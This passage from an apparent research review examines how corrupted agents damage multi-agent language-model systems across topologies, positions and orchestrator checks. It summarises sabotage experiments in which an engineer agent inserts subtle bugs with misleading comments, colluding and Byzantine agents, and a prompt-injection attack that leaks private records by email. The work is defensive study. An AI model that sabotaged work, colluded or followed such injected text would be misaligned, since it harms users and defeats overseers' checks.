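| Programs | 14.4 to 25.6 | 17.5 to 42.5 |
| Desktop | 2.3 to 9.1 | 9.1 to 15.9 |

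Roles therefore mattered more than topology in the browser, less on programs, and equally on the desktop. A designer would not have noticed the danger from ordinary performance tests, because the browser systems with specialists completed 95% to 98% of harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent.

### From a malicious user to a corrupted member

The attacker in all these runs is a malicious user, and Hagag and colleagues list hostile agents inside the system among the threats they did not study. Their results therefore can't show which topology best contains a corrupted worker. They also concern requests that an agent could recognise as harmful and refuse, whereas a wrong figure or a faulty line of code contains no such request.

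The results offer some evidence about how workers would respond to a corrupted orchestrator, because they would be in much the same position as the specialists in the email example. In the browser star with four GPT-4o specialists, the orchestrator let 55 of the 100 harmful tasks through, and the specialists stopped only two of them. On programs, the orchestrator let 119 of 160 through, and the specialists refused 51. The specialists were a very weak barrier in the browser setting and a moderate one on programs. These counts are only a rough guide, since the tasks that passed the orchestrator may have looked less harmful than the rest, and a corrupted orchestrator could word its instructions to deceive the workers.

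### Larger models sabotage better and repair better

In a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, McAllister and colleagues corrupted a member of a simplified version of MetaGPT. In this system, a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance (QA) engineer each act once, in that order. The corrupted engineer's profile describes a "Mischievous Software Engineer" who adds subtle bugs and misleading comments to a program that still runs.

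The researchers wrote this profile by hand. Profiles from AutoTransform often led the newer models to refuse, or called for errors that would stop the program from running. The handwritten profile presents the bugs as a way to test QA engineers, which may have made the models more willing to cooperate.

The chain worked on the same 164 short programming problems that Huang and colleagues used. Each run used one of ten openly available language models for all its agents. The models came from two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, and ranged from 0.27 to 27 billion parameters.

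In the first version of the chain, the QA engineer writes a report that no other agent acts on, and the engineer's program is the final answer. In the second, if the QA engineer reports a problem, the report goes to an additional agent, the Fixer, which writes the final program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the models with at least four billion parameters (4B).

| Model | No Fixer, sound engineer | No Fixer, corrupted engineer | Fixer, sound engineer | Fixer, corrupted engineer |
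|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 56.7 | 83.5 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 60.4 | 83.5 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 84.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5 | 70.7 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6 | 43.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

Without the Fixer, the largest Qwen model went from the best score in the table to the worst. McAllister and colleagues conclude that a more capable model carries out any instruction better, including one to sabotage. The four models too small for the table lost at most 2.4 points, partly because some solved few problems anyway. The trend is not perfectly regular, since the 12B Gemma model lost slightly more than the 27B one, but it agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that a rewritten profile damaged chains more on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5.

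With the Fixer, the same increase in ability helped the system. In one run, the corrupted engineer wrote a loop that skipped the last pair of numbers in a list and added a comment to justify the loop's limit. The QA engineer found the error and gave an input that exposed it, and the Fixer corrected the limit.

The researchers compared the sound and corrupted runs using McNemar's test, which counts the problems that only the sound chain solved and those that only the corrupted chain solved. The two counts should be about equal if the sabotage makes no difference. For the largest Qwen model, they were 88 and 0 without the Fixer, and 1 and 0 with it. After a correction for running ten tests, none of the ten models showed a statistically significant loss with the Fixer.

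The sabotage still had an effect. The 12B Gemma model lost 4.9 points, with 11 problems spoiled by the corrupted engineer and 3 accidentally fixed. Over all ten models, the engineer spoiled 27 problems and fixed 5, and those counts should be closer to even if the attack were harmless. The Gemma models account for 25 of the 27 spoiled problems.

McAllister and colleagues repeated the experiment with MetaGPT's original, longer prompts. The largest Qwen model lost 39.0 points without the Fixer and none with it. One small Gemma model scored higher with a corrupted engineer (40.2%) than without one (30.5%), because the original prompt often led it to write project plans and no code.

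### Errors that survived the check

With the four models of at least nine billion parameters, 19 problems still failed because of the sabotage:

- In seven cases, the QA engineer approved a faulty program. In one of these it listed an input from the problem and reported the correct output, although the program would have returned a different one. It had reasoned about the program without running it.
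- In eleven cases, the QA engineer reported a problem, but the Fixer's program still failed. One Fixer left the reported bug in place and added an unrelated change to make the program faster.
- In the remaining case, the QA engineer found the bug and mentioned "no issues" as the goal of the repair. The software that controlled the chain searched the report for that phrase, found it and skipped the Fixer.

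Running the program would have exposed the false report in the first group, so a check that runs tests might do better than one that relies on a language model's judgement. However, the problems were short and the saboteur followed a fixed profile. An attacker might do more damage by adapting to the QA reports, or by corrupting the architect and therefore the design that later agents rely on. McAllister and colleagues say the most pressing open question is whether repair still keeps up with sabotage in models with more than 100 billion parameters.

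McAllister and colleagues also conclude that the weakness Huang and colleagues found in chains may come from a lack of correction. Their description of the earlier experiment is questionable, because Huang and colleagues list MetaGPT's test engineer as the agent that delivered its final result. But the new comparison doesn't depend on that description, and Huang and colleagues' own Challenger and Inspector had a similar effect on a chain. Neither result shows that topology is irrelevant, because McAllister and colleagues didn't test a hierarchical or flat system, and either might have resisted the same engineer without a Fixer.

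### Corrupted agents in two software frameworks

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, corrupted agents in several interaction patterns and with many language models. They built systems of four specialists for news, education, finance, healthcare and law, and ran 50 tasks for each kind of attack. Half of their six attacks come from a user's request or a tool's output. The others corrupt members:

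- A Byzantine agent returns false, arbitrary or missing results.
- Two contradicting agents, which have similar functions, give conflicting information or plans.
- Two colluding agents cooperate on a harmful action.

The systems ran in AutoGen and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agent systems. In both, the specialists either follow an orchestrator or take turns in a fixed order. AutoGen's order repeats, so it is not a one-way chain. AutoGen also has a Swarm pattern, in which the agents share all messages and each chooses who acts next.

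The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over ten language models for AutoGen and seven for CrewAI. The brackets give the lowest and highest single-model rates.

| Framework and pattern | Byzantine agent | Contradicting agents | Colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator | 43.6 (20–60) | 9.8 (4–18) | 4.2 (2–12) |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 47.4 (26–66) | 23.2 (16–32) | 13.0 (6–34) |
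| AutoGen, Swarm | 47.4 (28–70) | 14.4 (4–32) | 2.8 (0–8) |
| CrewAI, orchestrator | 48.6 (34–62) | 20.9 (8–32) | 12.0 (6–24) |
| CrewAI, fixed order | 58.3 (40–84) | 32.9 (22–44) | 8.3 (2–12) |

Results for a single Byzantine agent in AutoGen support the view that the model matters more than the topology. The averages for the three patterns lie within four points of each other, while the models within each pattern differ by 40 points or more.

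Contradicting agents, by contrast, succeeded less often under AutoGen's orchestrator than in its fixed order with each of the ten models, perhaps because an orchestrator can choose between conflicting plans. The framework mattered almost as much as the topology. For the seven models that ran in both frameworks, contradicting agents succeeded in 11.1% of runs under AutoGen's orchestrator and 20.9% under CrewAI's, although the two systems have the same nominal topology.

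Part of the variation between models may reflect incompetence rather than vulnerability to attack, because a Byzantine attack counts as successful if the task fails, and some systems often failed without an attack. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash-lite used only 21% of the tools that harmless tasks required under AutoGen's orchestrator. A language model also judged the outcomes, and it agreed with human judges less well on Byzantine and contradicting agents than on most other attacks.

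Kavathekar and colleagues warn that an orchestrator is a single point of failure, but the agents they describe corrupting are specialists. They also tested a corrupted agent that argued but took no harmful action itself. This attack failed with every model and in every pattern. Abedini and colleagues' attacker often succeeded, but it only had to change multiple-choice answers.

### Evidence that topology matters more

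Some comparisons support the importance of topology. When Zhou and colleagues damaged messages, changing the topology rescued far more failed runs than changing the model did. In *MESA* (2026), which tests attacks on individual links between agents, average attack success on customer-service tasks ranged from about 35% in a chain to 10% in a fully connected group. The task also mattered, as the average for a debate was only 7%. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) traces whether details known to one agent reach the final response, and reports that topology affected the results about as much as the choice among four models.

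These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a factor looks more important when an experiment varies it more widely. In Hagag and colleagues' browser star, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B differed by at most six points. A researcher who tested only those three models in a star, and then changed GPT-4o's topology, would have found topology four times as important as the choice of model. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 included, the models differ by 36 points.

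Whether a better model helps also depends on the kind of fault. A better-trained model is more likely to refuse a harmful request, but in Zhou and colleagues' tests it seldom made up for lost messages. A more capable model can even make a system more fragile, as Qwen 3.5 27B did in the chain without a Fixer. Using a stronger model therefore helps against a malicious user, but it is a poor defence against a corrupted coder whose work no other agent can correct.

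### Whether a check is part of the topology

McAllister and colleagues consider their chain unchanged by the Fixer because every agent still acts at most once and in a fixed order. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper that argues topology matters more, defines topology more broadly, to include the order in which agents act and how the system combines their outputs. Under this definition, the Fixer changes the topology because the final answer no longer comes from the corrupted engineer.

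Even if topology means only who sends messages to whom, the chain is not a pure one, because each agent reads the output of all the earlier agents. The QA engineer therefore sees the uncorrupted architect's design as well as the corrupted engineer's program. In the run with the faulty loop, three uncorrupted agents had already specified the correct limit. These additional links may account for some of the chain's resilience, much as a second route protected Zhou and colleagues' flat system. An experiment that hid the earlier outputs from the QA engineer could test this.

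The QA engineer judges the engineer's work and the Fixer can replace it, as a higher agent does in a hierarchical system. The result is therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that a sound judge protects a system. But it weakens their explanation that the judge needs rival answers, because the QA engineer received only one program.

Many other designs combine a check with new links. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which systems with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that had harmed a one-way chain. A feedback loop lets an agent reject faulty work, but it also adds a link back to an earlier agent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the check from the effect of the link.

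McAllister and colleagues' two chains come closer to separating them. In both, a QA engineer reads the engineer's program, so having a reviewer can't by itself explain the improvement. The second chain gives the reviewer different instructions and adds an agent that acts on the reviewer's report. Without that agent, the corrupted program would have remained the final answer even if the review had been perfect.

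## How the position of the corrupted agent changes the damage

In several experiments, a corrupted agent did more harm at the hub of a star than on a leaf. The evidence on chains is divided. Chataigner and colleagues found that a bad answer changed more decisions when it entered near the end, while other studies suggest that an error at the start is worse. Both can be true if later agents can correct a wrong answer but not a wrong description of the task.

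### One biased answer in five arrangements

Chataigner and colleagues gave groups of five agents three yes-or-no tasks, each named after the dataset it comes from:

- Adult: does this person earn more than $50,000 a year?
- COMPAS: will this person commit another crime within two years?
- Diabetes: will this patient return to hospital within 30 days?

Each task had 1,000 cases, half of them men and half women, and the right answer was "yes" for half of each sex. Every agent received the person's full profile and gave an answer with a short justification. All agents in a group ran on the same model, one of five from the Qwen and Gemma families.

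The experimenters then replaced selected answers with prepared ones. The prepared answer was "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, with a crude stereotype as the reason. On the income task, for example, the reason given for each "no" was that women are well known not to earn that much.

The five arrangements worked as follows:

- Chain: each agent sees the profile and the previous agent's answer, and the fifth agent decides.
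- Cycle: the fifth agent's answer goes back to the first agent, which reconsiders its own earlier answer and decides.
- Star: the hub answers first, the four leaves respond to its answer, and the hub then decides.
- Fully connected: all five agents answer independently, revise their answers twice after reading everyone else's, and vote.
- Mesh: this works like the fully connected group, except that each agent reads only three of the others.

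The main measure is the share of decisions that differ from those in a matching run without prepared answers. Some models make different decisions from run to run even without interference. This variation was negligible for the two Gemma models and for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning, so their results are the easiest to interpret.

A change of 27% on this measure is more than half the change that would occur if a group started with every case right and then fully adopted the bias. In a balanced sample, the prepared answer is right in half of the cases, so such a group would change only 50% of its decisions.

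Replacing an answer corrupts an agent only briefly, because the agent behaves normally afterwards. This makes no difference in a chain, where each agent answers only once. In the star, however, the hub answers twice and behaves normally the second time, and in the flat groups the affected agents answer normally at least once more before the vote. The chain therefore faced a harsher test than the other arrangements. The experimenters also never replaced the final decision, so no run measures the damage from an agent that is corrupted when it decides.

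### The hub and the leaves of a star

With Qwen3-8B, a prepared answer at the hub changed about 27% of the leaves' decisions. It also changed about 22% of the hub's own final decisions, even though the hub was working normally by then and had four replies to consider. Replacing the answers of one, two or three leaves hardly changed the hub's final decisions. Replacing all four changed about 13.5% of them, still less than one prepared answer at the hub did.

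These leaves read the hub's answer before forming their own. In the experiments of Abedini and colleagues, every agent first answered alone, but the attacker then kept arguing for ten rounds. Under both procedures, a corrupted agent did the most damage at the hub.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues found an even larger gap in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which tested two star-shaped systems built with the frameworks CrewAI and LangGraph. They planted a false claim in one agent and measured how widely other agents repeated or relied on it (the infection rate). The rate was 100% in both systems when the claim started at the hub. It was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when the claim started at a leaf.

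Zheng and colleagues also compared the hub and leaf positions, but in their groups of seven with only one good agent. That agent ran on a stronger model than the rest. Moving it from the hub to a leaf lowered the group's average accuracy from 87% to 74% on mathematics and from 94% to 34% on a safety test. The comparison therefore measures how far a good agent's influence reaches, and good answers, like bad ones, spread more easily from the hub.

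A second experiment by Zheng and colleagues makes this reach easy to count. They estimated each agent's confidence from the internal activity of its language model, and agents adopted a neighbour's answer if the neighbour was more confident. At first, only the good agent was right. Afterwards, the number of agents with the right answer depended on where the good agent was:

| Position of the good agent | Agents with the right answer |
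|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 7 of 7 |
| Fully connected group | 7 of 7 |
| In a chain | 3 of 7 |
| Leaf of a star | 2 of 7 |

We would expect these numbers if the good agent convinced all its direct neighbours and nobody else. A hub has six neighbours, an agent inside a chain has two, and a leaf has one.

Position changed how many agents were wrong, but the group's final answer was right on every question in all four cases because the aggregation rule chose the answer with the highest average confidence. A majority vote would have given the wrong answer in the chain and in the star with the good agent on a leaf.

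Zheng and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tolerate faults even at critical positions. The fall from 94% to 34% on the safety test is hard to reconcile with this, although the tests were very small. Their paper also describes placing corrupted agents at the ends and in the middle of a chain and at different levels of a tree, but the appendix it cites lists these placements without results, so its evidence on position comes from the star arrangement.

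### Early and late positions in a chain

In the chain that Chataigner and colleagues tested with Gemma-4-26B-A4B, replacing the first agent's answer with a prepared one changed 17% of later decisions, while replacing the fourth agent's changed 30%. The increase was larger on two of the three tasks, from 19% to 40% on COMPAS and from 22% to 38% on Diabetes.

The two overall figures are averages over different numbers of agents, because four agents follow the first one and only the deciding agent follows the fourth. The effect usually weakened from one agent to the next, so a bad answer at the start probably changed fewer than 17% of the final decisions. The gap between early and late positions is therefore probably larger in the final decision than in the averages.

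The trend was not perfectly regular. With Qwen3-8B, the effect on the next agent in line varied. Replacing the first agent's answer changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, while replacing the second agent's answer changed 32% of the third agent's.

A corrupted agent can change a group's decisions without making them more biased. In chains, Gemma-4-26B-A4B tended to move away from the stereotype, so its figures measure how much a bad message disturbs the group, not how far the bias spreads. Qwen3-8B did adopt the bias. Chataigner and colleagues measured this by comparing how often the system answered "yes" for men and for women when "yes" was correct. The gap between the two rates grew by up to 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the cycle. In the fully connected group, it grew by at most 0.25, and that took four corrupted answers out of five.

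To test whether the stereotype itself was responsible, they also inserted answers that did not depend on gender. These answers also changed many of Qwen3-8B's decisions, often more than the biased answers did, but the changes did not consistently favour the stereotype.

### Results for the cycle and the flat groups

In the cycle, replacing the fifth agent's answer changed about 14% of the first agent's final decisions, while replacing the fourth agent's answer changed about 28%, even though it had to pass through the fifth agent first. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent recognises a crude stereotype when it reads one directly, but may fail to recognise the same bias after the fifth agent has reworded it.

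The agents' explanations fit this account. In a sample of decisions that Qwen3-8B agents reversed on the income task, the agents sometimes rejected the argument from gender but still changed a correct answer. They now dismissed women's education or capital gains as insufficient evidence, and accepted evidence for men that they had earlier found too weak. An agent that receives such a message sees a biased decision with a reasonable-looking explanation.

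The final decision also changed less in the cycle than in the chain, wherever the prepared answer entered. The deciding agent in a cycle can compare the new message with the answer it gave earlier.

Prepared answers from one to three agents had little effect in the fully connected group and the mesh. With Qwen3-8B, four corrupted answers changed about 12% of decisions in the fully connected group and 10% in the mesh. The vote then removed part of the damage. In one mesh condition, 10% of the agents' decisions changed but only 5% of the group's did.

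The agents' return to normal behavior helped the flat systems considerably, so this result supports them less strongly than it appears to. An agent that began with a prepared answer could still cast a sound vote at the end. In the study by Abedini and colleagues, the attacker never gave up its false answer and often succeeded in fully connected groups.

### How an early error can fade

Each agent after a corrupted one is another opportunity to correct the error. Suppose that each later agent has a 30% chance of correcting it, so that 70% of the errors pass each step. This rate is an assumption chosen for illustration. In a chain of five agents, the share of errors that reach the end is then:

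| Corrupted agent | Later agents | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.7⁴ = 24% |
| Second | 3 | 0.7³ = 34% |
| Third | 2 | 0.7² = 49% |
| Fourth | 1 | 70% |

The calculation treats the later agents as independent, but agents that share a model are not. Early errors would therefore fade more slowly in a real chain than in the table.

Some experimental evidence supports combining what happens at each step. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error. They combined these measurements along the paths that messages take to predict how much the final output would change. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was about 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that related the original error directly to the final output. However, the measurements describe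 changes in the content of messages, as scored by another language model, and a changed message doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

An early error also leaves agents time to repeat work. In Zhou and colleagues' message-fault experiments, a worker that lost an observation could often look at the website again, but no agent did so after the later handoff.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found signs of such repairs in records of failed runs. Human labellers had marked the decisive mistake in many of these runs. Where the paper traced the failure to a later step, the marked mistake was usually a real error that the agents had repaired, and a later error that no agent corrected had caused the failure.

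### How an early error can do the most harm

Agents can correct an error only if they have something to compare it with. Suppose the shop in the earlier example wants a program for daily sales, but a corrupted planner asks for weekly sales. The designer, coder, reviewer and tester may all do their work perfectly and still approve the wrong program. If they have only the planner's requirements, they have almost no chance of noticing the error, however many of them there are.

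*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports ten real runs in which the failure began when a manager gave its group a garbled or substituted task, so the agents that answered never saw the original question. These cases are consistent with Huang and colleagues' small test, in which corrupted task-givers did slightly more harm than corrupted workers.

Yu, Lu and colleagues tested six arrangements of agents, using three Qwen models, on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error in the input that all the agents share lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when the same kind of error was in a single agent's input.

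A shared error also reduced accuracy more in some arrangements than in others. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with feedback.

A corrupted orchestrator that writes every worker's instructions could cause a shared error of this kind. But the comparison changes both how early the error enters the process and how many agents read it, so it can't separate the two effects. An early agent whose message reaches only one successor might do much less harm.

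Xie and colleagues placed a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six frameworks they tested, all the agents eventually adopted it, including in systems with a reviewer. They also found that later corrections of a false claim had to deal with more contaminated messages, rising from an average of one round at the second step to 3.9 rounds at the sixth. These figures do not measure how often late corrections fail.

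*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) cites work on past failures by Liu and colleagues as confirmation that errors from early stages dominate later failures. Tracing failures back to their causes gives weaker evidence than injecting faults, because a set of failed runs leaves out the runs in which agents corrected an early error in time.

### Whether later agents can see the original task

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to the original task lets later stages correct an early error. The four stages of their chain extracted the facts from an arithmetic problem, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. They inserted a false intermediate step and a wrong answer at the first stage. In one condition, the three later stages saw only the previous stage's message.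 In another, they also saw the original problem.

The table gives the percentage of 120 problems that the chain solved without and with the fault:

| Model | Problem hidden from later stages | Problem shown to later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 → 20.8 | 86.7 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 → 20.0 | 80.8 → 57.5 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3 → 19.2 | 82.5 → 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 → 13.3 | 38.3 → 36.7 |

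With the first three models in the table, the chain kept between 23% and 37% of its fault-free score when the problem was hidden and about 70% when it was visible. Llama solved so few problems without a fault that the experiment could not detect whether a fault lowered its score.

Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the stage right after the fault. With Qwen3-14B, the chain then kept 76% of its fault-free score, up from 37%. Showing the problem to the remaining stages as well did not increase this percentage, partly because the fault-free score also rose.

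To test whether the later stages benefited from the content of the problem or merely from a longer prompt, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks. With every word blanked, Qwen3-14B's performance under the fault was 22% of its fault-free level, and it rose to 69% as more words became visible. Showing the problem helped even when each stage already received all the earlier messages, since those messages contained the fault.

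This difference in access can explain much of the disagreement about chains. In the chain that Chataigner and colleagues tested, every agent had the complete profile and could answer the question itself, so later agents could treat the first agent's answer as an opinion and revise it. In a chain that divides the work, a later agent may depend on the first agent for the facts or even for the question. Chataigner and colleagues call the division of tasks, particularly in chains, a promising subject for future work.

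In the experiment by Bu and colleagues, the fault always entered at the first stage. Their results therefore show when an early error can be corrected, but not whether a later error in the same chain would have been worse.

### Random faults and chosen targets

Whether a star withstands an attack better than a flat group depends on how likely the hub is to be the corrupted agent. Abedini and colleagues report attack success rates of 0.65 with the corrupted agent at the hub, 0.24 with it on a leaf and 0.33 in a fully connected group. The averages and thresholds below are new calculations from these rates and do not appear in their paper.

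If each of the six agents is equally likely to be corrupted, the star's average rate is:

(0.65 + 5 × 0.24) / 6 = 1.85 / 6 = 0.31

The star is then slightly safer than the fully connected group. Now let p be the probability that the corrupted agent is the hub. The star's average rate is 0.65p + 0.24(1 − p), and it equals 0.33 when:

p = (0.33 − 0.24) / (0.65 − 0.24) = 0.09 / 0.41 = 0.22

The star therefore loses its advantage once the hub's chance of being the corrupted agent exceeds about 22%. That chance is 17% under random corruption, so an attacker with a slight preference for the hub would reverse the ranking. An attacker who reaches the hub half the time would have an average success rate of about 0.45.

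The star's small safety margin therefore matters most when an attacker can choose a target. A designer who worries about a fault in an arbitrary member can reasonably prefer the star, but only with some language models. The same calculation for each model gives:

| Language model | Star, random member corrupted | Fully connected | Hub's chance at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.66 | 55% |
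| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 | 0.09 | 7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.26 | 0.20 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 2% |

With GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, a fully connected group is safer than a star even when the corrupted agent is chosen at random. These models already resisted the attacker well in a fully connected group, so a star could offer little improvement, while a corrupted hub could still do great harm. The lowest thresholds are rough because they depend on differences of only a few hundredths between published rates, but they show that the overall figure of 22% is unreliable for any particular model.

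The rates also come from tests in which the attacker argues persistently for a false answer. An agent that is wrong by accident would probably persuade fewer agents from any position, and the thresholds for accidental faults could be quite different.

In a real system, the hub's chance of corruption is rarely exactly one in six. A hub reads more messages than any leaf, so it has more chances to make a mistake or take in harmful text. But workers usually handle the websites and documents that come from outsiders, and a designer can protect one hub with a stronger model or tighter access more easily than six peers. Distance from outside content is not enough protection on its own. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with the right to execute actions can be exposed to harmful influence through the agents they rely on.

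### An experiment that would settle the question

Chataigner and colleagues varied the position of the corrupted agent but let every agent see the whole task, while Bu and colleagues kept the fault in one position and varied what the later agents could see. A study that varied both would test whether access to the task determines which does more damage, early or late corruption.

An experiment on the effect of position would keep the agents, model and aggregation rule the same throughout. It would corrupt each position in a chain in turn, including the agent that delivers the answer, and each corruption would last for the whole run. The later agents would see the original task in half of the runs and only the previous agent's message in the other half. The experiment would also compare corrupted agents that give a wrong answer with ones that misstate the task. It would measure damage in the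 final output rather than average it over the remaining agents.

If correction explains the pattern, early wrong answers should do less harm than late ones when the task is visible, and this difference should shrink or disappear when the task is hidden. An early misstatement of the task should do great harm when the task is hidden and much less when it is visible. If early corruption did more harm than late corruption even when the task was visible, something else would have to explain the pattern, perhaps the number of agents that build on the error.

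Experimenters repeating the procedure in a star and a fully connected group would also have to vary the number of recipients separately from the sender's position, because a hub's message reaches every leaf. They should publish the damage for each position, as Abedini and colleagues did, so designers can weight the results by how likely each agent in their own system is to be corrupted.

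## When an orchestrator stops a corrupted worker's output, and when it passes it on

An uncorrupted orchestrator limits the harm from a corrupted worker only if it stops the worker's false results. It has to notice that a result is false and then get a correct one from somewhere else. Most experiments measure only whether the final answer was right, so they can't show which step failed.

### Detecting a false result and replacing it

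An orchestrator can detect a false result in several ways:

- It can compare the result with a second answer to the same question. A disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which.
- It can run a test. A compiler catches syntactic errors in a program, but a semantic error appears only if the test includes the right output.
- It can compare the worker's report with the original evidence, such as the document or web page that the worker read.

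These methods differ in what they give the orchestrator to replace a corrupted output. A second answer is a possible replacement. A failed test shows only that the program is wrong, so an agent still has to write a better one, as the Fixer did in McAllister and colleagues' chain. With the original evidence, the orchestrator can redo the work if it has the tools and the time. The supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical system had a single worker, so it had no other source when that worker's evidence went missing.

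### The chance that a false result does damage

A small model shows how detection and replacement combine. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose a corrupted worker returns a false result. The orchestrator detects it with probability d, and after rejecting it obtains a good result with probability g. The task succeeds only if both steps succeed, so the chance of failure is:

1 − dg

With d = 0.8 and g = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.72 = 28%. The table splits the failures into false results that the orchestrator accepts and those it rejects but can't replace.

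| d | g | Accepted | Rejected but not replaced | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 80% | 100% |

In the last row, every task fails even though the orchestrator detects 80% of the false results. In those 80% of runs, it can report that it has no reliable result, and a person can take over. This matters a great deal if the result is a payment or a drug dose. The benefit disappears if the orchestrator accepts another false result in place of the one it rejected.

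A designer gains most by improving whichever of the two probabilities is lower. With d = 0.8 and g = 0.3, the system fails 76% of the time. Raising d to 0.9 reduces this to 73%, while raising g to 0.4 reduces it to 68%. Giving the orchestrator a better language model may therefore help less than adding a second worker.

An orchestrator may also reject sound results. If it does so with probability f, a task with a sound worker fails with probability f(1 − g), because a false alarm does no harm when another good result is available. With f = 0.1, the failure rate is 1% if g = 0.9 and 10% if g = 0. An orchestrator that can't replace the results it rejects therefore lowers the system's accuracy, and its only benefit is to warn that a result may be bad.

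### When the orchestrator may be corrupted too

Adding an orchestrator also adds an agent that an attacker can corrupt. Suppose the worker is corrupted with probability c and the orchestrator, independently, with probability q. Suppose also that a corrupted orchestrator always ruins the task and that there are no false alarms. Without an orchestrator, the worker's result is the final answer, and the system succeeds with probability 1 − c. With an orchestrator, it succeeds with probability (1 − q)(1 − c(1 − dg)). The orchestrator is worth having only if:

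q < 1 − (1 − c) / (1 − c(1 − dg))

With c = 0.1, d = 0.8 and g = 0.9, the limit is 1 − 0.9/0.972 = 7.4%. The orchestrator has to be somewhat less likely to be corrupted than the worker it checks, because it fixes only some of the worker's failures but causes a failure whenever it is corrupted itself. With g = 0, the limit is zero, so adding an orchestrator with any risk of corruption lowers accuracy.

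The limit rises when one orchestrator checks several workers. Suppose five workers each do a separate part of the task, every part has to be right, and the other numbers stay the same. The system succeeds with probability 0.9⁵ = 59% without a check and 0.972⁵ = 87% with a sound orchestrator. The orchestrator is therefore worth having if its own chance of corruption is below 32%.

The calculation assumes that the worker and the orchestrator become corrupted independently. This is too optimistic if a corrupted worker can persuade the orchestrator to act on its behalf, because the orchestrator then fails in the cases where it should stop the worker's output.

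### A data leak through one corrupted worker

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a corrupted worker can make the rest of an orchestrator's system serve an attacker. In their main set-up, one worker looks up employee records in a database and another sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one with social security numbers. The database worker can read the private table only when a user with the right privileges makes the request. The attacker has no such privileges but can place hostile text in the public table.

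A privileged user then asks an ordinary question, such as which department an employee belongs to. The attack succeeds only if the private numbers reach the attacker by email. The system ran 3,000 times with each of five language models, all now fairly old. The table shows the average number of requests per leak, with ranges across three database sizes.

| Language model | Attacker knows the database's layout | Attacker does not know it |
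|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Even a low leak rate can matter in regular use. Naik and colleagues point out that at one leak per 500 requests, a company of 100 people who each make one request a day could lose its data within five days.

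The hostile text also disrupted the users' ordinary work. GPT-4.1 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without an attack but only 62% to 78% with one. An orchestrator that detects an attack in time to prevent a leak may therefore still fail to answer the user, because it lacks a sound result.

Naik and colleagues also tested systems in which the orchestrator and the workers used different models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the workers, the system leaked once per 6 to 16 requests, only moderately better than with GPT-4.1-mini in every role. With the models swapped, four of the six conditions produced no leaks, and the other two produced one per 84 and one per 250 requests.

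Naik and colleagues explain that the weaker worker paraphrased the hostile text, which obscured its purpose. The orchestrator received the paraphrase and had no direct sign of an attack. In the filter model, d was low because the orchestrator could check only the worker's account of the evidence. Giving it the original database entry might have raised d, but would also have exposed the orchestrator directly to the hostile text.

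The researchers also compared the database worker on its own with the same worker under an orchestrator. This test had no email worker, so the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table. When the attacker did not know the database's layout, adding the orchestrator made leaks more frequent with GPT-4.1, from one per 167–250 requests to one per 42–63. Leaks also became more frequent with GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but less frequent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

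The database worker could do this copying itself before reporting to the orchestrator, so a check on its results might come too late to prevent the harm. This may help to explain why Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data here but never by email. Naik and colleagues suggest instead that its training had taught it to recognise suspicious emails. They recommend checking every message between agents as well as every exchange with the user.

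### Errors that the workers make themselves

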